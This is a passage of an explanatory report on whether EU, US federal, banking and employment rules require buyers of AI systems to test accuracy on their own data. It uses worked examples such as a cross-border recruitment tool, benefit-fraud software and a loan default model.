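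On a narrow reading, deployers have no duty to test a system's accuracy in their own operating conditions before using it. The drafters could have written one, since Article 9 sets out detailed testing requirements for providers. They also specified when some duties must be met before use. Article 27 applies "prior to deploying" a system, and Article 26 requires employers to inform workers before using one at the workplace. The deployer's duty to monitor has no such wording and makes most sense once the system is running. Article 26 also protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when arranging human oversight. Since a breach can cost millions of euros, a court might hesitate to find a duty that the Act does not state.

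On the broad reading, a short local test is one of the "appropriate" measures that Article 26 already requires, because it gives the deployer information it needs to comply. A deployer can hardly tell whether its input data is representative without comparing its own cases with those the provider tested, and it can't recognise a fall in accuracy without a starting figure. A supervisor who has never seen the system's local error rate may lack the competence the article requires. Public bodies must also identify specific risks to specific groups before they start using the system, and those risks include how often it is wrong about each group.

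The narrow reading, which does not require deployers to test accuracy locally, fits the text better. A deployer can compare its input data with the provider's description without scoring any outputs. It can also use the provider's accuracy figure as the starting point for monitoring, even if that figure poorly predicts accuracy at its own site. The broad reading describes well what a careful deployer would do, but it creates a duty to test locally out of several duties that a deployer could meet without such a test.

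A deployer has a much firmer duty to test locally if the provider's instructions require it to validate the system on its own cases before use, because failing to follow the instructions breaches Article 26. In practice, the provider may therefore decide whether its customers have to test. Some providers will want the clause because it moves work and blame to the customer, much as OpenAI does by telling users in its terms to evaluate the output for their own use. Others will leave it out because a product that needs a three-month trial is harder to sell. A vague instruction to "ensure suitability" would give the provider some protection without specifying how many cases the customer should test or what result is good enough.

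A public buyer can also put a test in the contract, and the EU has model clauses for public buyers of AI.

### When a buyer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer takes on all the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or makes a "substantial modification" to it. Broadly, that means a change the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Moving a threshold within the range given in the instructions should not count. Retraining the model on local records might count, unless the provider had planned for it. The rule could therefore discourage useful local tuning like that done by hospitals with Epic's second sepsis model.

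A deployer also becomes the provider if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants would probably become a provider this way. It would have to test the chatbot against metrics set in advance, document the results and monitor it, though it may be among the employers least prepared to do the testing. An employer that bought a finished recruitment tool would have only the deployer's duties.

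The original provider must give the new provider technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failures, and allow targeted access for testing and validation. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which gives chatbot companies a reason to include that statement in their terms.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or component used in it to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The agreement is meant to let the provider comply with the Act, and it gives the deployer no access of its own. If the summarising tool in the earlier example of the clinic and its referral letters counted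 as high-risk, its provider would be entitled to help from the model developer, but the clinic would still depend on what the provider put in the instructions.

### Real-world testing under Article 60

Article 60 lets providers, alone or with a deployer, test high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. They need an approved test plan and, outside law enforcement, normally the informed consent of the people involved. The test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

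Article 60 is the part of the Act that most resembles an operational test, but it allows providers to run one without requiring them to. It also fits badly with the usual purchase, in which the product is already on the market and the deployer wants to know whether it works locally. A hospital that runs a silent trial of such a product is not doing an Article 60 test, and would have to work out for itself how Article 26 and data protection law apply. Article 60's consent rule helps protect people, but it could also bias the results if those who refuse differ from those who agree.

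### The 2026 amendment, the guidelines and the standards

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. It was signed on 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July. Lawmakers postponed the duties mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

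The amendment did not change Article 26, but it changed some other rules for deployers. They previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of knowledge about AI, and now have to support the development of that knowledge. Deployers that must assess the impact on fundamental rights can now refer to parts of their data protection assessment instead of repeating them.

Deployers also gained permission to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This could make it easier to check accuracy for different groups, which was difficult in the Stanford audit because the demographic data was poor. Lawmakers added a sentence saying the permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. This somewhat supports the narrow reading, since they could have required a check on local data and expressly declined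 to.

Other changes may help deployers indirectly. Providers and suppliers now risk fines if they fail to cooperate as Article 25 requires. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Article 26, which the original Act did not require. The guidelines could clarify whether "appropriate" measures include a local accuracy test, but the amendment sets no deadline for them. Guidance on providers' monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties start.

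The European Commission has so far concentrated on which systems are high-risk. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Commission consulted on a draft from 19 May to 23 June. In that draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), the Commission promised further guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers and noted that its guidelines are not binding.

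Harmonised standards matter more to providers, because a system that meets one is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, had been published that month and that the rest were still in development. A draft on risk management went to the Commission before its public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Until the remaining standards are ready, each provider must decide for itself how to measure accuracy and how much is enough.

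### A recruitment tool that crosses a border

Suppose a Spanish company sells a tool that scores job applications, and a private supermarket chain in Finland buys it through a local reseller. The Spanish company trained the tool on applications to Spanish employers. The tool accepts applications in Finnish because it uses another firm's language model to read the text.

On Spanish applications, the tool passes 85 of every 100 candidates whom an experienced recruiter would shortlist, but in Finland it passes only 60. Its training data included few Finnish vocational qualifications, and it marks down young men for gaps in their work history caused by compulsory military service, which Spain no longer has. For every 100 of the chain's applicants who deserve to be shortlisted, the tool will reject 40, not the 15 the chain would expect from the Spanish figure.

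The table shows what each party would have to do once the high-risk duties apply.

| Party | Main duties | Must it measure errors on the chain's applications? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model developer | Agree in writing what information, access and help it will give the Spanish company (Article 25(4)) | No |
| Spanish company (provider) | Test against preset metrics, use data suited to the intended setting, state accuracy and its limits, and monitor after sale (Articles 9, 10, 13, 15 and 72) | No, though it may need other Finnish data |
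| Finnish reseller (distributor) | Check that the tool has its CE marking, declaration of conformity and instructions (Article 24) | No |
| Supermarket chain (deployer) | Follow the instructions, assign oversight, check input data it controls, inform workers and applicants, keep logs, monitor and report (Article 26) | Only if the instructions require it, on the narrow reading |

The chain does not have to assess fundamental rights under Article 27, because it is a private company that does not provide a public service. A Finnish public hospital that bought the same tool would have to do the assessment, but could complete it without measuring the 60 per cent.

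If the Spanish company's instructions limit the tool to Spain, the chain breaches Article 26 by using it in Finland, and might even become the provider by changing the tool's intended purpose. If the Spanish company advertises the tool for the whole EU but has only Spanish data, it has probably breached Article 10.

The gap can remain even when both sides behave reasonably. Suppose the company adds 300 applications for Finnish office jobs to its test data and finds that the tool does somewhat worse on them. It reports this in the instructions, along with the Spanish figure. The chain reads the instructions, trains two recruiters to oversee the tool and starts using it for shop and warehouse jobs, which the instructions allow. Both could plausibly argue that they have complied, but nobody has tested the tool on applicants for Finnish supermarket jobs.

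Monitoring may not reveal the problem either. The recruiters see the candidates the tool passes, and most of those may be good. They don't see any of the 40 it wrongly rejected unless they also read a random sample of rejected applications. The company could close much of the gap by requiring that check in its instructions.

The date the tool first went on sale could matter even more. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk duties do not cover a system that was on the EU market before they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale anywhere in the EU. If the Spanish company sells its tool to one employer in Madrid before 2 December 2027, it could sell the same design to the Finnish chain in 2029, and neither the company nor the chain would have any of the duties in the table. Retraining the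 tool on Finnish applications might count as a significant change, in which case all the duties would apply. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities but has no end date for private employers.

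## What public procurement rules say about testing

US federal agencies have a more explicit duty to test AI before using it than deployers have under the EU AI Act. The duty comes from two memoranda that Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) sets out how agencies should use AI and manage its risks. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) sets out how they should buy it.

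OMB does not appear to have withdrawn or replaced either memorandum. A draft federal contract clause cited both in March 2026, and agencies were reporting on their compliance with M-25-21 in April. Neither memorandum covers national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the testing rules. M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an untested system can't use it to force a test.

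### Which systems agencies must test

The duty to test covers "high-impact" AI. M-25-21 defines this as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as people's rights, safety or access to public services. It lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. A system can be high-impact even if a person reviews its output.

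An official can still decide that a particular use on the list is not high-impact, but must put the decision in writing and notify the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. The decision depends largely on what counts as a principal basis. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies in August that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category that needs extra risk management.

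That may be right for some tools. If 400 people apply for a job and a recruiter reads every application with an AI score beside it, the score may make little difference. If the recruiter reads only the 50 highest-scoring applications, the AI has in effect rejected 350 people. An agency could describe both arrangements as supporting a human decision, but only the recruiter who reads everything has a chance of noticing a good candidate with a low score.

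### What the test must show

For high-impact AI, M-25-21 requires agencies to develop pre-deployment testing and plans for reducing risk that "reflect expected real-world outcomes". An agency without access to the model, code or data must still test the system. It can send queries and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. Researchers tested Epic's sepsis models even though the company would not reveal them.

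The agency must also complete an impact assessment before deployment. The assessment must state the expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process, support it with specific metrics or qualitative analysis, and explain why the data suits the purpose. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system's development reviews the assessment and records any concerns, but doesn't have to repeat the test. The official who accepts the risk sees those comments and signs.

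M-25-21 sets no minimum accuracy or sample size and does not expressly require the agency to test on its own cases. An agency would struggle to predict real-world outcomes without such cases, so a local accuracy test is the natural way to comply. But a large agency may have hundreds of offices or hospitals, and the right threshold for Epic's second sepsis model varied considerably between four health systems. One careful test at headquarters could therefore satisfy the memorandum and still be a poor guide to accuracy at any particular site.

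### A purchase from start to finish

Suppose an agency wants software that flags possibly fraudulent benefit claims. A vendor says its product catches 80 per cent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 3 per cent of honest ones. If 1 per cent of the agency's claims are fraudulent, the software would correctly flag 80 of every 10,000 claims and wrongly flag 297. If the software wrongly flags 6 per cent of honest claims at this agency, perhaps because many claimants have irregular incomes, it would wrongly flag 594.

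The table shows when the agency might find this out. The rules come from M-25-22, except the test before use, which comes from M-25-21.

| Stage | What the agency has to do | Who tests | On whose data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market research | Should seek realistic demonstrations and tests, where practicable | Vendor or agency | Not specified |
| Tender | Must tell vendors what documents it will need for a high-impact use | Nobody | None |
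| Selection | Must test proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" | Agency | Not specified |
| Before use | Must test high-impact AI | Agency, or vendor running the agency's test data | Not specified, but must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Operation | Must have a contractual right to evaluate the system regularly | Agency, or vendor under close supervision | Data the agency has defined, for independent evaluations |

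Demonstrations during market research should closely reflect the intended operating environment, including the agency's own networks. Such a demonstration could show that the fraud software cannot read the agency's old claim forms. It is less likely to show the false alarm rate, because a demonstration on 50 claims would probably include no fraudulent claims and, at the vendor's stated rate, produce only one or two false alarms.

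The agency could learn much more while comparing bids, for example by running each finalist's product on 2,000 past claims that investigators have already checked, 250 of them fraudulent. This would measure the share of fraud caught to within about 5 percentage points and the false alarm rate to within about 1 point, enough to distinguish a false alarm rate of 3 per cent from one of 6 per cent. The past cases would still leave out any fraud that investigators had never discovered. M-25-22 suggests that agencies consider building a test environment on their own networks for such tests.

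An agency can still run the same test after signing the contract and before launch, but a bad result is harder to act on by then. Staff may have spent months connecting the software to other systems, and the losing bidders may no longer be available. Neither memorandum requires the contract to make payment depend on passing an accuracy test. M-25-22 strongly encourages agencies to define the results they want and test vendors' claims before award, and it allows payments that reward good performance. It also requires official authorisation before an AI system starts operating, but that approval concerns information security rather than accuracy.

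### Who holds the test data

The most detailed testing rules in M-25-22 concern the contract, which must allow the agency to evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months. In an independent evaluation, the agency must use data it has defined itself. That data should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to the data the system handles in use.

Vendors often validate their products on cases that differ from the buyer's, or tune them to the test, and these rules address both problems. For the fraud software, the agency could set aside a random sample of recent claims from several offices and have investigators check them without seeing the software's scores.

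M-25-21 may seem to conflict with this because it lets an agency without access to the model give test data to the vendor. The agency can reduce the problem by sending the claims without the correct answers and scoring the outputs itself. But the vendor will still have seen the claims and could label them and use them to tune its product.

M-25-22 also lets the vendor do the testing "when most appropriate". The agency must then monitor the work closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. A spreadsheet showing the score and outcome for every claim would meet that standard, unlike a brochure with a single accuracy figure. Supervised vendor testing may be the only realistic option for a small agency without data scientists. But it gives the vendor considerable freedom unless the agency chooses the cases and the threshold.

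The contract must not stop an agency from disclosing test results internally, so the team that tested a product can warn colleagues who use it. But the word "internally" means a contract could still ban publication, as some software contracts do.

M-25-21 requires ongoing monitoring after launch that can detect changes in the system, the data and the way people use it. M-25-22 encourages agencies to require that vendors meet performance standards before installing a new version, or return to the old one if the new one falls short. This is good advice for a product that changes often, but an agency can leave these terms out of the contract.

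### Practicability, pilots and waivers

Neither memorandum defines "practicable". An agency might decide that testing bids is impracticable because it has no checked claims to test them on, the budget year is ending or 12 vendors have applied. Some flexibility is sensible because testing 12 products thoroughly could cost more than a small contract is worth. The agency could test only the two or three finalists, but M-25-22 does not require it to record why if it does less than that.

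The phrase mainly weakens the test that would help an agency choose between products. It does not qualify the duty in M-25-21 to test high-impact AI before use. For AI that is not high-impact, the test at selection may be the only one the agency has to attempt, because M-25-22 requires the contract to permit later evaluations but sets no fixed schedule for them.

M-25-21 exempts pilots "of limited scale and duration" from its minimum practices for high-impact AI, including pre-deployment testing, but sets no maximum size or length. The chief AI officer must certify each pilot, and the agency must keep a central record. People should be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

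A pilot can be a good way to test a system, particularly as a silent trial, in which staff do not act on the alerts. But the exemption also covers pilots in which staff do act on them, and it does not require a pilot to produce an error rate. A federal agency that ran a pilot without counting errors, as Rite Aid did, would still have to test the system before full deployment, so the main risk is to people in the pilot, which the agency could keep extending.

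Waivers have stricter conditions. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a specific system if meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must explain the decision in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The officer cannot delegate this responsibility, and the agency must publish a summary. The National Law Review reports that the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

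An agency can avoid testing more easily by deciding that the system is not high-impact than through a waiver. That decision exempts the system from all the minimum practices at once and requires no finding that testing would do harm.

### What agencies had done by April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices for high-impact AI, and had to stop using systems that did not comply. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Much of the evidence comes from agencies' published inventories of AI uses, which are self-reported.

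| Agency | High-impact AI after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Listed one use and said it had paused or ended any that did not comply |
| NASA | Listed one use, with no completed independent review and monitoring plans still in progress |
| State | Retired one use; gave no information about an appeal process for two others |
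| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; had not met all requirements for another |
| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had published no updated inventory |

Veterans Affairs had by far the most work to do of the agencies whose numbers FedScoop gave. Its systems include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations, where a missed case can be fatal. The department completed the fields for 90 systems and withdrew four others, which suggests the deadline had some effect. But M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish error rates, so a patient can't tell from a completed field how often a tool misses a tumour at the local hospital.

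An agency's general assurance is weak evidence, as NASA's case shows. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact AI system had the proper guardrails, but the agency's inventory listed the independent review as incomplete.

The two systems the Department of Energy reclassified were Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a related tool for building assistants, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An assistant that drafts emails probably isn't a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, so the change may have been correct. But the same product could become high-impact if a manager used it to decide whom to dismiss, so outsiders cannot check the classification without knowing how staff use it.

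Agencies seem to have made little use of waivers. Most did not mention any, and the one that FedScoop describes exempts a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The Department of Energy had classed that tool as not high-impact, so it did not need the waiver.

The missing inventories matter more. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and look for a match in a database. The department classes the app as high-impact, and photographs taken during an operation may be as poor as many on Rite Aid's watchlist. Without an updated inventory, the public could not see whether the department had even reported testing the app before use. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told FedScoop that this did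 not excuse missing a deadline everyone knew about.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out that agencies had been able to prepare for more than a year. The Biden administration introduced similar practices in March 2024, and the Trump administration kept many of them.

### The General Services Administration's AI clause

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, proposed standard contract terms for AI in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft would give the government the right to test an AI system at any time, as configured for government users, with its own benchmarks. The contractor would have to provide tools for running those tests automatically. The government could keep its test questions and methods secret, and could suspend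 the system until the contractor fixed any performance problems.

Several other parts of the draft would have helped an agency test a product. The draft would have required contractors to supply existing documents on known limitations and performance, along with information the agency needed for its impact assessment under M-25-21. Contractors would also have had to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to a new model before withdrawing the old one. The overlap was to last at least 30 days for a major version and at least 15 days for a minor one. In 30 days an agency could rerun a fixed set of test cases, but it might see very few new examples of a rare condition.

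GSA published a revised draft of its proposed AI clause on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that it covered only large language models that process government data, and left out those built into common commercial products such as word processors or incidental to a contract's main purpose. GSA kept the right to run unannounced benchmarks, and would have to reveal them only if it cited biased AI as its reason for acting against a contractor. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision also exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, which could make it harder for an agency to learn how a vendor had tested its product.

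After receiving more than 75 comments, GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and that it would take effect on 19 October. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of government-wide contracts on 6 November. The final version covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Unlike the June draft, it expressly includes document and productivity tools with language model features.

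The government still "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of the large language model. It can assess bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and can suspend use at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that materially worsens performance or truthfulness.

This right is different from a local accuracy test. A benchmark usually uses the same questions for every product. Suppose GSA asks a chatbot 1,000 general questions and it answers 960 correctly. An agency then connects it to a manual of benefit rules so staff can ask who qualifies for help. If the manual is out of date, the chatbot may give wrong answers about the newest rules despite its 96 per cent score. Only a test with the agency's own questions, manual and settings would find the problem.

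An agency could use the GSA clause to run that test, because the government chooses the benchmarks. It might take 300 real questions from staff, have specialists write the correct answers and rerun the set after each update. Automated scoring works well when each question has one right answer, but the agency would need human reviewers to check summaries of long case files for omissions and invented details. The clause gives the government the right to test but does not require testing.

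The clause also does not cover many of the systems with the clearest local accuracy problems. The March draft covered AI systems in general, but GSA limited the later versions to language models. This leaves out ordinary fraud scores, sepsis alarms and face recognition, unless a product also includes a language model that meets the clause's conditions. M-25-21 and M-25-22 still apply to an agency that buys those systems, but the agency has to write its own contract terms for testing.

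Much of the public argument was about political bias. Earlier drafts required models to follow "unbiased AI principles", but the final clause mostly drops that phrase and asks instead for reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but says it is unclear what "ideological content" means. That ambiguity also makes bias hard to measure. Two reviewers can usually agree on whether a chatbot gave the correct income limit for a benefit, but they may disagree about whether an answer is ideological, and an error rate means little without an agreed reference standard.

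### Europe, Britain and Canada

The EU has model contractual clauses that public buyers can add to AI contracts. The March 2025 version includes a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. The full set makes many of the AI Act's duties for providers contractual obligations to the buyer, including testing before delivery. The buyer can also ask the supplier to test the system in the buyer's environment. A Finnish public hospital buying the Spanish recruitment tool could use this to have the tool tested on Finnish applications, which the Act does not clearly require. The clauses are voluntary, and the hospital would still have to decide which applications to include and what result is good enough.

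The British government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, advises departments to test products fully before deployment and keep checking them in use. It is guidance and gives departments more freedom than M-25-21 gives US agencies over high-impact AI.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets binding rules for federal systems that make or support administrative decisions. Before launch, departments must test the data for unintended bias and other factors that could make outcomes unfair. When a department buys proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test it. That right helps protect against secretive vendors, but a department could check its data for bias without measuring how often the system's decisions are wrong.

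### Purchases without a tender

Rules tied to a tender apply only when a tender is held. Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed city employees in seven US cities about how they buy AI, and found that cities often acquire tools without one. A department may buy something too cheap to need competitive bids or accept a free trial. A supplier may also add AI to software that the city already uses. In each case, the city can miss the usual chances to compare products, ask for test results or negotiate the right to run a test.

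Federal agencies could also fail to test new AI features because they don't notice that a vendor has added them. M-25-22 does not apply to common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. For products it covers, it says only that agencies should consider requiring vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. The duty to test in M-25-21 depends on how an agency uses AI, not how it bought it, so it would still apply if a caseworker began relying on a new "suggest a decision" button to refuse benefits.

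## Rules on user testing in banking, hiring and health care

No general US law makes a private company test the AI it buys. Banks, employers and hospitals have rules for their own sectors, some much older than current AI. Bank regulators have given the clearest instructions for checking a vendor's model against the buyer's own results, but in April 2026 they said they would not criticise a bank just for failing to follow their guidance.

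### How a bank tests a model it cannot see inside

For 15 years, the main text for banks was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger of losses or bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published the same text. OCC (2011) told banks to get test results and known limitations from the vendor, and to assess how well the development data represented their own situation. After reviewing the vendor's evidence, banks were still "expected to validate their own use of vendor products" and to keep checking the products against their own outcomes.

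Suppose a bank buys a model that estimates each borrower's chance of defaulting within two years, and the vendor keeps the code secret. The bank takes 2,000 past loans that the vendor has never seen and gives the model only the information the bank had when it made each loan. It then compares the predictions with what happened, which regulators call outcomes analysis.

| Risk group | Loans | Predicted defaults | Range that chance would usually explain | Actual defaults |
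|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 10 | 4 to 16 | 11 |
| Middle | 600 | 24 | 15 to 33 | 39 |
| High | 400 | 40 | 28 to 52 | 62 |

The model ranks the three groups correctly by risk, but it badly underestimates the risk in two of them. A bank that relied on these predictions would set the middle group's interest rates for a 4 per cent default rate when the actual rate was 6.5 per cent.

The bank can also benchmark the model, which means comparing it with another model or data source. If its old model predicts 105 defaults on the same loans, the bank needs to find out why the new one predicts only 74. The OCC warned that a close match can give a bank "a false degree of comfort". Two models built on data from the same economic boom could both be too optimistic.

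A bank without access to a vendor model's code can still do sensitivity analysis by changing one input slightly and watching the output. If an extra $10 of monthly income doubles a borrower's estimated risk, the model is unstable. This analysis can expose odd behaviour without data on loan outcomes, but it can't show how many borrowers will default.

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that found serious faults in a model was supposed to stop using it or restrict its use very tightly until the faults were fixed. In this example, the bank might let the software approve low-risk loans and send the rest to a loan officer. It should then track how often officers overrule the model. If their changes consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revising.

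Outcomes analysis in lending cannot cover rejected applicants, because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. Testing a model that predicts default within two years also requires two years of outcomes, so the OCC recommended adding early warning measures, though not as a substitute for the full test. Missed payments in the first few months would be one such measure.

### What replaced the 2011 guidance

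On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew the 2011 text and issued a shorter one. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main principle that sound practice includes validating vendor models, through the bank's own staff or outsiders, and using outcomes analysis to check that the models are accurate and remain fit for purpose.

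The 2026 text gives banks more freedom over when and how to do this. The 2011 text called for a review of every model at least once a year, while the new one lets the timing vary with the model and its use. Under both, a bank should generally validate a model before first using it. The 2011 text made an exception where a bank could not feasibly validate in time, for example because it had too little data. The 2026 text gives "an urgent business need" as an example, which a bank could invoke much more easily. The bank should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use.

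The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied it, states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote in the Federal Reserve's version, regulators may still act against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor management of model risk. They could therefore still act against a bank that lost heavily on an untested default model, but probably would not if the bank skipped the test and avoided heavy losses.

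The guidance covers conventional statistical models and other AI, but excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It therefore covers the default model in the example but not a chatbot that tells customers whether they qualify for a loan. The agencies called generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and left each bank to choose suitable controls. An opinion article in American Banker complained that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. The exclusion is understandable, because a method built around numerical predictions does not apply easily to free text. But a bank can still count a chatbot's wrong answers, and the guidance does not explain how many it should tolerate.

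Examiners did not wait for a replacement. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

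The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI and doesn't describe how capable a bank's software is. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and it ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a failure could cause (OCC, 2026). A simple agent that can start payments might need closer control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

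The OCC's framework has components on testing and vendors, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that it creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. Ideas from the model risk guidance "may be instructive", and monitoring may cover rare but harmful errors as well as average performance. An examiner can now ask how a bank tested its chatbot, but would have difficulty faulting the bank for giving little detail.

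### When an employer can borrow someone else's study

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The guidelines cover tests and other methods that employers use to choose staff, so they also cover software that scores applicants. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal laws against job discrimination. The law firm Seyfarth describes the guidelines as the EEOC's longstanding framework for judging how employers validate their selection methods.

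The employer has to show validity only if the method has an adverse impact on a racial, ethnic or sex group. As a rule of thumb, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If software passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's, which is below that threshold. The Code of Federal Regulations (1978) encourages but does not require employers to use valid methods even without adverse impact. Software that picked applicants at random would usually pass men and women at similar rates, so the employer would usually not have to show that it could identify good workers.

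An employer that must show validity can use a criterion-related study, which checks whether people with higher scores later do better at the job. Section 7 of the Guidelines allows the employer to use a study from the vendor or another employer on three conditions. The study must clearly show that the method is valid. Job analyses must show that workers in the job studied and in the employer's own job perform substantially the same major work behaviours. The study must also have examined fairness for the groups that matter in the employer's labour market, although an employer that can't feasibly study fairness itself may sometimes use a study that didn't examine it.

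If a vendor has shown that its interview software predicts the performance of call centre staff at an insurance company, a phone company might rely on that study for its own call centre after analysing both jobs. It could not rely on the study to hire engineers. Even for the call centre, it would need its own study or another solution if some other difference, such as interviews in a different language, was likely to affect validity significantly.

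These conditions are stricter than the usual practice of accepting a vendor's accuracy figure, but they don't always require a local test. That seems a reasonable compromise for a small employer, because a company that hires ten people a year would need decades to collect enough results for a useful study of its own.

Under Section 9, a vendor's reputation, promotional literature, testimonials, sellers' credentials and figures on how many others use the product cannot substitute for evidence. None of these shows that high scorers do the job better. In health care, Epic's first sepsis model was widely used but performed poorly.

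### The Guidelines in late 2026

The Guidelines may not remain in effect much longer. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded on 9 June that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The dispute concerns disparate impact, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group, even if the employer did not intend that effect. The Justice Department argued that the EEOC's approach pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results.

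JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the office also objected to the validation rules themselves, calling the technical process "incomprehensible" and far beyond what Title VII requires. The National Law Review adds that validation studies have long made employers' testing programmes costly and hard to defend. Cost is a fair complaint, particularly for small firms, but without some study an employer can't tell whether the software it buys is better than chance.

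Employers can still be liable for disparate impact because the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Title VII requires an employer to show that a practice with such an impact is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Individual applicants can still sue, and a vendor's brochure would probably be weak evidence in court.

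The EEOC's plans for the coming year include rescinding the Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stressed in July that the agenda was a statement of intent. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. If the Guidelines are rescinded, employers will lose the detailed conditions for relying on someone else's study, but the law that gives them a reason to have a study will remain.

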